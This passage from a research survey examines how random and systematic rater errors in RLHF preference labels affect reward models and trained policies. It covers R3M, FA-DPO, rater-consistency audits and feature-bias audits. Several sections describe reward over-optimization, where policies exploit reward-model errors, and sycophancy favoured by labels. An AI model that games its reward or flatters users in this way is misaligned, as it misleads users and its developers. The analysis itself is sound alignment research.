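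Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite case in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, using a different simulation of HalfCheetah. They reversed the labels only on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps. With 6 percent of labels reversed, the policy earned 94 percent of the return it would have earned with the true reward. This fell to 84 percent with 12.5 percent reversed and to 9 percent with 25 percent reversed. Few human raters would make such mistakes by accident, but a shared misconception or deliberate sabotage could produce them.

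### Methods that model the errors

If errors follow a pattern, a developer can try to learn the pattern along with the reward. The method of Bukharin and colleagues, called R3M, gives each pair its own correction δ. If z is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(z + δ) + λδ

with δ at least zero. A positive δ explains a surprising label without changing the reward, and the penalty λ discourages the model from using this excuse too often. The best value is δ = log(1/λ − 1) − z, or zero if that is negative.

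R3M limits how much any single label can change the reward. With the ordinary loss, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 5 percent has a gradient of 0.95. With R3M and λ = 0.7, the gradient never exceeds 0.7, and every label with a probability below 30 percent reaches that limit. Below 30 percent, the loss is linear, like the unhinged loss that resists random flips. But if raters share a bias, their labels still push the reward in the same direction, though less strongly.

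R3M's guarantee also requires errors to be rare. Its bound on the squared error of the rewards includes the term 4s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the total number of labels. If 10 percent of labels are corrupted, this term stays at 0.4 however much data the developer collects. It approaches zero only if the share of corrupted labels does, and a fixed pool of raters does not make errors at an ever lower rate as it labels more data.

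In practice, R3M still did better than the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings across three simulated robots and three types of error. One type was a consistent bias, in which raters gave too much weight to the end of each clip. Under the strongest version of this bias, R3M raised the Ant robot's return from 77 to 82 percent of what the true reward would give.

Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with DPO and applied it to human labels without adding errors. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the outputs against those of a model without preference training. The win rate rose from 59.9 to 64.1 percent on Anthropic's dialogue data and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent on Reddit summaries. R3M gave a positive δ to only 1.2 percent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 percent of the summary labels. Labellers disagree on more than a quarter of the summary pairs, so R3M probably left most departures from the majority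 uncorrected.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from its features. Their method, FA-DPO, can use the lengths of the two responses, how probable the language model finds them, and their current reward scores. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and ε is the pair's estimated flip rate, the loss is

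−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

When the model gives the recorded label a probability p of 0.1, the ordinary loss is 2.30. If the pair's estimated flip rate is 0.9, the loss falls to 0.20, because a flip would explain the label. Above a flip rate of one half, training pushes the model towards the opposite of the recorded label.

Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to a formula based on such features, then tested the models on pairs with unflipped labels. The table shows accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter model on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the chosen responses are easy to tell from the rejected ones. The second column shows the score a model would get if it learned the flipped labels perfectly, assuming the test pairs resemble the training pairs.

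| Labels flipped | Perfect copying | Ordinary DPO | Correction with one flip rate | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| 10% | 90 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 80 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 70 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 99.0 |
| 40% | 60 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

Ordinary DPO stayed within four points of perfect copying at every flip rate, so hardly any of the patterned errors cancelled. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, which assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, helped at low flip rates but not at high ones. FA-DPO recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. On UltraFeedback with 40 percent of labels flipped, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 65.0 to 78.9 percent.

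The test favours FA-DPO because the formula that created the errors has the same form as the one the method fits. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but the formula it fitted still had the right form. On UltraFeedback's original labels, where the true pattern is unknown, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than one trained with the best alternative, but its responses did not win more often.

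The two guarantees behind FA-DPO also depend on each other. The method learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and the right flip rates if the preferences are accurate. In practice, it alternates between estimating the two and relies on the language model learning mostly correct preferences early in training.

FA-DPO cannot model a consistent preference for longer responses, because its features include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. It therefore assigns the same flip rate whether the better response is longer or shorter, although this bias flips labels only when the better response is shorter.

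Filters that discard surprising labels, such as RIME's, also miss any error the model has already learned. In 94 percent of the settings in Li and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, at least one algorithm without a filter did better than RIME.

### Whether abler models copy errors more exactly

A more capable model can represent more distinctions, including those that predict when a rater will be wrong. It may therefore learn rater errors more accurately and gain less from training on many imperfect labels.

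This must happen in the limit. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that has unlimited data and fits its labels perfectly has a PGR of zero. Two of their results also suggest this pattern. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap left by a given supervisor. On the reward-modelling task, accuracy declined during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

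In their most direct measurement, however, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although all of them had trained to match the same labels. The trend was strongest on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. Lang and colleagues' account suggests that this happens because a better representation places questions with the same correct answer closer together, so a mistake has more correctly labelled neighbours and is harder to copy. Consistent with this, when Le and colleagues penalized students for moving away from their pretrained representations, the part of the transfer gap due to the teacher's errors fell from 1.15 points to 0.23.

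But the errors in these experiments came from smaller language models, and a large model may have no features that track where a small one fails. It is more likely to have features that track human errors, because it learns from huge amounts of text in which people express judgements, including mistaken ones. Burns and colleagues list this as a major reason their results may be too optimistic. The effect could be large, since equally capable students in the readable-label test lost nearly all their advantage once the supervisor's answer became easy to predict.

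Greater capability can therefore make a reward model either more or less likely to learn its raters' errors, depending on whether the correct answer or the error is easier to predict. When the errors are subtle reasoning mistakes, a stronger model is probably more accurate than its raters. If raters simply prefer longer answers, even a small reward model can learn that error exactly, and there is no obvious reason a larger one would not.

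## Studies of real human labels: how much of the error is shared

When researchers flip labels themselves, they know which ones are wrong. Real preference datasets don't record this, so studies of human labels have to infer the errors from other signs, such as a rater contradicting an earlier answer, raters repeatedly favouring the same feature, or a reward model improving after someone changes the labels. These signs show that part of the error is systematic, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

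### Raters who contradict themselves

If errors were random, the same person would sometimes answer the same question differently. For their position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in PRISM and in *PluriHarms*, a dataset in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people judge how harmful 150 prompts were. Both datasets contain ratings on a 100-point scale, not choices between two responses. The results therefore apply only indirectly to preference labels, because a rater who scores everything 20 points lower one day is inconsistent but would still put any two responses in the same order.

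PRISM found 683 pairs of similar items in which the same person had rated both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs, or 20 percent. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical responses, so in the others the rater may have noticed a real difference. In 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were all the same, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

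Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. They picked these cases because the scores differed, so the counts don't show how common either kind is among all ratings.

Raters who have no opinion may give ratings that are close to random. If they form an opinion on the spot, it can depend on the wording, and if a phrase affects most people the same way, their errors will be shared. *PluriHarms* allows a small test of this. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they consider the same request in different words.

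| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual raters were about equally unstable on the last two requests. For the app, their ratings changed in both directions, so the average moved by only 1.1 points. For the reactor, more of the changes went the same way, and the average fell by 14.9 points. The first wording of the reactor request mentioned "ignoring alarms", while the second used the more technical "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Adding raters would give a stable answer about the app, but for the reactor it would only confirm that the two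 wordings get different answers.

The comparison uses only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Still, it shows that we cannot tell from a rater's inconsistency whether the errors will cancel across raters.

### Strict and lenient raters

In the paper's best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgement on 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. The way they measured inconsistency makes it doubtful that the removed raters were making mistakes. If those raters had been, the result would be strong evidence of a shared bias.

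Without using repeated ratings, they calculated how much each rater's scores varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose their 150 prompts from these.

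Suppose five prompts on one theme run from mild to severe. A rater who scores all five at 90 counts as perfectly consistent, while one who distinguishes between them more carefully, scoring them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, counts as much less consistent. The first rater also has the higher average. The measure may therefore partly separate strict raters from those who distinguish more between prompts. That could help explain why less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), even if nobody made a mistake.

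The two headline numbers also look smaller in the paper's appendix. The 13.2 points are the difference between the means of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure may come from adding these, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent.

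Some of these reversals would happen with any change of raters. *PluriHarms* was designed to have 84 percent of its prompts in the middle five of the 11 harm levels, so many verdicts were probably close to the threshold. The simulation did not include a random half of the raters for comparison.

The difference between the two halves is more than five times its standard error, so chance does not explain it. But without a standard for how harmful a prompt is, we can't tell whether the strict or the lenient raters are mistaken. Filtering changed whose views the majority represented, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

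Li, Mire and colleagues also tested whether raters' backgrounds explain their ratings. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3 percent of the variation, or 6.9 percent with interactions between traits included. Features of the prompts accounted for 27.3 percent. Recruiting a different mix of people might therefore change typical ratings less than one would expect from arguments about rater diversity. But a bias that all 100 raters shared would not appear in these figures, because it would not vary between raters.

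### Preferences that lean one way

Another approach is to look for features that raters consistently favour. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on seven preference datasets, without choosing the features in advance. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model wrote a description of each feature after reading pairs in which it was prominent. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

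The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the approximate reward gap each preference would create between two otherwise evenly matched responses. A 14-point change, for example, corresponds to a 57–43 split.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | −0.64 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | +0.38 |
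| Anthropic dialogue | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | −0.28 |
| Anthropic dialogue | Gives advice without first asking a clarifying question | +7 | +0.14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | +0.16 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | −0.16 |

These gaps are all smaller than the 0.85 implied by a 70–30 split, so they would mostly change the order of fairly close pairs. But a reward model trained on thousands of relevant pairs can learn even a small preference precisely.

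These preferences are not necessarily errors. The aversion to uncertainty in Anthropic's data could plausibly be one, because people who can't check an answer may take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo on overconfidence in human feedback. But many uncertain responses are also less helpful, and raters may have disliked them for that reason. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so their audit cannot measure how often raters chose a confident but false answer.

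In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, one of the largest effects. The raters probably weren't hostile to the subject, since three quarters of them identified as politically left or centre. After reading the pairs, the researchers concluded that sustainability was not relevant to the prompts. The labels may therefore be right, but a reward model could still learn to penalize the subject on prompts where it matters.

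Many preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. If a developer combines these datasets, opposite preferences may partly cancel unless the reward model learns to distinguish the kinds of conversation. Raters preferred direct answers and structured formatting consistently across datasets. But in Community Alignment, where the dataset as a whole strongly favours lists, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of raters prefer paragraphs.

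Length bias also varies between datasets, so a developer can't assume that its size in one will hold in another. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 percent. But for large collections of public votes between chatbots, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that length is a dominant stylistic influence and that controlling for it substantially changes the ranking of models.

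The features account for much of what reward models learn from these conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the features alone scored 0.672 on average, while a reward model given the full text scored 0.766. This shows that a few recurring preferences strongly influence the labels. It does not measure how much of the learning is bias, because some of the features describe real quality, such as staying on topic.

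### Changing one feature at a time

An audit of existing labels can't separate a feature from whatever tends to accompany it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore created pairs meant to differ in only one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote.

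On average, adding a feature made people slightly less likely to choose a response (a correlation of −0.12) but made reward models more likely to prefer it (+0.36). The four reward models had all trained on the same public collection of preference data, so the researchers looked there for the source of the difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, the labels favoured that response 54.4 percent of the time. When only one used list formatting, they favoured it 65.5 percent of the time.

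One explanation is that responses with technical terms often contain more information, so the labels favoured them for a good reason. Without that difference in information in the rewritten pairs, people no longer favoured the jargon, but the reward models still gave it higher scores. If this explanation is right, a reward model can learn a systematic error from labels that were mostly right. However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs were different from the sources of the training labels, so the two groups may have had different tastes.

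In the sycophancy results, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. Other evidence suggests a stronger human bias toward sycophancy. An influential analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, cited by both *Reward Bias Substitution* and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted human preference.

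Both findings could be right. The flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested was obvious, with lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Quiet agreement with a mistaken belief is harder to notice. The participants had not written the queries and may not have shared the opinions in them. If raters reward agreement more when the belief is their own, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, a test with outside raters would miss most of the effect. With only 100 pairs, a result of 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so a small preference for flattery could have been missed.

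Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the rewritten pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably due to random error in the human votes. On the sycophancy pairs, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they still disagreed with the majority on 40.6 percent of individual pairs, compared with 50 percent for two independent coin tosses. Comparing how often each group chooses a feature is a better test of shared bias than comparing their choices pair by pair, because random errors on individual pairs mostly cancel in the overall rate.

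### Cleaning labels with reward models

If wrong labels harm a reward model, finding and correcting them should improve it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's dialogue data, using their ten reward models. The models' average predictions contradicted about a quarter of the training labels.

One of the disputed pairs has a label that few people would defend. The user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the chosen response was "That's a tough one." The rejected response gave a paragraph of sensible advice, and the models scored it 5.86 higher on average.

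To measure the effect of such labels, the researchers divided the training pairs into ten groups by the average reward gap that the ten models predicted, and trained a new reward model on each group. Training on either of the two lowest groups harmed performance on the validation set. The group with the largest gaps was not the most useful, and the researchers suggest that its pairs may contain simple patterns that do not generalize well.

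The lowest groups would do the same harm if the errors were random, so the harm does not show that the errors are systematic. Suppose every error were random and the ten models had learned the true ranking. The pairs on which they disagreed with the raters would then be the mislabelled ones. Selecting only those pairs would give the errors a consistent direction, and a new model trained on them would learn the reverse of the true ranking. In the full dataset, the same errors would be scattered among correct labels on similar pairs and would mostly cancel.

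A quarter of the labels is also not an unusually large share. If Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers are equally accurate, their 63 percent agreement implies that between 24.5 and 37 percent of labels would differ from the majority preference even without any shared bias.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues proposed reversing labels that appeared wrong and softening labels on pairs with a gap near zero. They also changed the loss to require a larger gap for pairs with a stronger preference. They report that reward models trained with these methods made reinforcement learning more stable and significantly improved the final language model. This result combines several changes, so it does not isolate the gain from correcting labels.

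The method is also circular, because it checks the labels with models trained on those same labels. In the earlier example, a bias towards length gives the worse response 62 percent of the votes. Reward models trained on many such pairs would score the longer response higher, so the method would count the 38 percent of labels that favour the better response as errors. Reversing those labels would make the vote for the worse response unanimous. Using ten models does not prevent this, since all ten would have learned the same bias.

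Reversing the minority's labels to correct them can do damage even when the models are right about which response is better, because it removes the information about the size of the reward gap. Softening the labels on pairs with a gap near zero helps only with the closest cases.

GPT-4, which was not part of the ensemble, mostly agreed with the reward models on the labels they contradicted most strongly. This is only a partial check, because GPT-4 could share some of their preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that more recent language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. A validation set cleaned by GPT-4 may therefore favour reward models that share its preferences. A stronger test would have several new raters judge a sample of the disputed pairs without seeing the original labels. This would show how many of the corrections match the majority of new raters,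 although it would still miss any bias they shared with the original raters.

### Correcting one kind of label

Another option is to find and correct one specific kind of error, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals in Chatbot Arena. Voters strongly preferred responses that complied with a request, including many that provided unsafe content. The researchers trained one reward model on the original votes and others after reversing the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest.

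Guessing on RewardBench 2 would be right 25 percent of the time. The model trained on the original votes got 8.9 percent of the safety questions right. The model trained with 1,000 of those labels reversed got 46.2 percent right, and its performance on the other parts of the benchmark did not change measurably.

The score of 8.9 percent is among the clearest signs that errors in real human labels can lean in the same direction. Random errors can lower a reward model's accuracy towards chance, but they should not push it far below. This model had learned a consistent preference opposite to the one the benchmark rewards. Many of the voters probably meant what they chose, so their labels are errors only by the developer's safety standard, and reversing them replaced the voters' preference with the developer's.

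A shared preference can distort a test set as well as a reward model. The same votes are used to rate chatbots on Chatbot Arena, and when Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by adding examples instead of reversing labels. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and kept the rewrite as the rejected response. Further training on these pairs cut the average difference between how often reward models and people chose responses with a given feature from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, while the average RewardBench score hardly changed.

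The improvement came mainly from jargon and vagueness, which the reward models had clearly overrated. Disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The original models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the additional training made them penalize both too much. Correcting for a bias without first measuring it can introduce the opposite bias.

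### Where random error is a reasonable assumption

The assumption fits best when one response is clearly better and raters can see why. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences in such cases, and any mistakes are likely to come from lapses in attention. The Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues studied are a reasonable example, since the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers more often than a single labeller did.

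The assumption that errors are independent fits less well when raters may judge by a visible feature instead of by quality. Formatting, a confident tone and refusals all moved labels in a consistent direction in at least one large dataset. Harm judgements can also depend on how alarming a request sounds. The assumption is hardest to defend when raters lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, because they then have to rely on such features. Audits of subjective conversations cannot measure this problem, because measuring it requires questions with known answers, judged under the same conditions as the rest of the data.

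To check how consistent raters are, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing them 5 to 8 percent of their items a second time. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If raters gave the same answer about 70 percent of the time, 500 repeats would measure that rate to within about 2 percentage points, but 20 repeats from one person would measure that person's rate only to within about 10 points. Repeats would expose a rater who scores the same greeting at 10 and then at 100, but not one who always prefers the more confident answer. To detect that bias, developers would also need pairs in which only the tone differs.

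## Results after optimization: policies trained on noisy-label reward models

A bias towards confident answers may lower a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs by only a few points, yet a policy trained against that model can learn to sound confident in every answer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the general danger that optimization amplifies the errors a reward model learned from noisy labels. Experiments on policies mostly test random errors, and their results range from a modest loss of quality to no gain at all.

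### Why optimization finds the errors

In best-of-N sampling, the simplest kind of optimization, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then orders 75 percent of random pairs correctly, and its average error on a random response is zero. But the best of 16 responses by learned reward scores 2.5 above the average, and half of that is error. True quality rises by 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model.

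Quality never falls in this example, however large N becomes, but it can fall if some of the reward model's errors are rare but large. If one response in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the top score, such responses appear in only 0.2 percent of random pairs, so accuracy hardly changes. But best-of-16 sampling returns a flawed response on 1.6 percent of prompts, and best-of-1,000 sampling does so on 63 percent.

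Reinforcement learning also changes which responses the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the reward model then scores only the current policy's responses, so its accuracy on benchmark pairs from other sources may be misleading.

A reward model can score well on held-out pairs and still produce a policy that fails under stronger optimization. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that tried to open a drawer by sampling movements and favouring those with a high learned reward. The researchers' labels matched the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs where they chose a winner, and the resulting reward model was right on 97 percent of held-out pairs. With 300 of these labels and the weakest search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With a stronger search, it failed in all 20 because it pulled about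 10 centimetres short of the handle.

That failure probably happened because the labels contained too little information about the movements that the search reached. Label noise can't explain it. On the same task with simulated labels, harder search lowered the true return from 707 to 504 with 500 labels, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. More labels were not always enough. On a second task with 2,000 labels, hard search still lowered the return from 977 to 319.

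### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

The number of comparisons limits how far a policy is worth optimizing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for this limit. The paper's divergence budget, K, is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence allowed between the optimized and original policies. Best-of-N sampling uses a budget of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.0 for N = 8,192.

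The theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt, so it measures how far labels carry over between prompts. For any policy,

average gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum comes from the budget. A policy that stays close to the original can't concentrate on the rare best responses, so its gain is at most σ√(2K). The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as σ√(2 log m).

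Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when both K and the number of comparisons, M, are large. They take about √(2M) responses, compare each pair once and rank the responses by their share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives 774 responses with 773 comparisons each. If the labels are independent draws from the Bradley-Terry formula, the errors in each response's share of wins mostly cancel, and the loss from noise goes to zero as M grows. The attainable gain therefore grows as √min(log M, K) with or without this kind of noise.

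This growth is very slow. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40 percent, and doubling it again adds less than 3 percent. The formula also implies that K should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the available gains, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for a single pass on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they applied best-of-N sampling for many values of N and recorded the highest average gold reward.

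The noisy condition covered the two smaller models, and 33.6 percent of its labels differed from the noiseless ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each curve explains.

| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |

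Growth remained roughly logarithmic under noise, although the points fit the curve less closely. The noisy results don't distinguish √log M from log M. They also don't isolate the effect of labels, because the researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest.

A high R² shows that the points follow the curve closely, but noise could still have lowered the curve substantially. The paper plots gold reward for both conditions but gives no figure for the loss. The law suggests a moderate loss. If noise made 300,000 labels only as useful as 30,000 clean ones, √log M would fall from 3.55 to 3.21, or about 10 percent. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the actual percentage could be quite different.

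The result covers only errors that are independent and more likely on close pairs, not a bias that raters share. If a shared bias varied as much as true quality and independently of it, a reward model trained on unlimited labels would deliver 71 percent of the attainable gain, like the one in the best-of-16 example. The researchers also selected from sampled responses instead of training a policy, and they list policy training and human labels as future work.

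### How win rates fall as noise increases

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained policies using DPO on a 770-million-parameter T5 model. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and dialogue responses, and the researchers corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of the labels. They measured how often the gold model scored the trained policy's response higher than the original model's.

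Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30 percent and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. The policy still won more than half of its comparisons at 45 percent noise, but won less than half when the labels were completely random.

The theory of random flips predicts this steepening if gains depend on the logarithm of the number of useful labels. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of M labels makes them worth about (1 − 2ε)²M clean labels. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10 percent lowers the natural logarithm of that number by 0.4, and the next three ten-point increases lower it by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4. Going from 40 to 50 percent removes all the remaining information.

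Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise. The first flipped each label with the same probability, the second drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula with an adjustable temperature, and the third added a normal error to each response's gold reward before comparing the two. At equal noise rates, the three did similar harm, and the paper concludes that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion holds only for errors without a pattern. The third kind was meant to represent an imperfect reward model, but its errors were drawn independently, while a real reward model repeats its errors across responses with the same features.

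The type of noise affected which remedy worked. The researchers dropped pairs with small gold reward gaps, which removed more than half the data at a confidence threshold of 0.8. The filtering consistently improved the policy under the second and third kinds of noise, where errors fall mostly on close pairs. It did not help with uniform flips, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate as the full set. A developer could not copy the method exactly, since it uses the gold model to choose the pairs.

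### When more optimization makes the policy worse

The connection between label noise and over-optimization goes back to *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a simulator of human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* found that policies optimized against a reward model trained on human labels won more comparisons at first, then fewer as optimization continued. The same decline appeared when the labels came from 13 simulated annotators and a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, but not when they came from a single GPT-4 prompt.

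Further tests showed that the flips caused most of the effect. With best-of-N sampling, win rates kept rising when the researchers flipped none of the labels or 17.5 percent of them, but eventually fell when they flipped 25 or 35 percent. They inferred that inconsistency among human raters partly explains over-optimization in practice.

Human judges also compared some of the trained policies with an OpenAI model. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 44 percent of the time. Training on the heavily flipped simulated labels left it at 43 percent, while the consistent GPT-4 labels raised it to 50 percent and human labels to 55 percent. A single human label differed from the majority about 35 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4, so the noisier labels produced the better policy. GPT-4's labels were consistent, but the preferences they reflected differed somewhat from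 people's. The human-trained policy also had an advantage because the project's crowdworkers both supplied the training labels and judged the results.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25 percent of the labels in a setup based on an OpenAI experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. That experiment had found over-optimization without label noise, so noise is not the only cause of over-optimization. Coste and colleagues trained small reward models on comparisons for 46,000 prompts and used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses.

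Combining five reward models, trained on the same labels with different random seeds, improved gold reward over a single model at the largest N by up to 30 percent with clean labels and up to 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimization, but using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models prevented it.

The five models' scores differed from each other much more after training on noisy labels, which is why the penalty worked. When random errors leave a response's score poorly determined, chance differences in training make the five scores diverge. Neither remedy would detect a bias in the labels, because all five models would share it.

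With reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues needed a divergence penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimization of a single noisy reward model, and this penalty reduced performance considerably. Conservative ensembles of reward models needed a penalty of only 0.01.

More recent experiments also found that noise makes extended training riskier. Zhang and colleagues optimized policies against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with noisy labels and one without. Gold reward kept improving with the clean model but declined late in training with the noisy one, and the policy trained with the noisy model also moved further from its starting point. The clean model's policy won 74.3 percent of its comparisons, while the noisy model's policy won 48.7 percent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15 percent label noise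 lowered gold reward for every algorithm it tested, including its own method, which still did best.

### Reward-model accuracy as a predictor

Developers can't measure gold reward, so they usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (2024) tested how well this works. Nine reward models each chose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

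The table gives each reward model's accuracy on earlier votes about hard prompts and the score of the policy trained with it. The untrained model scored 1178, and the scores have margins of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy, % | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
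| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |

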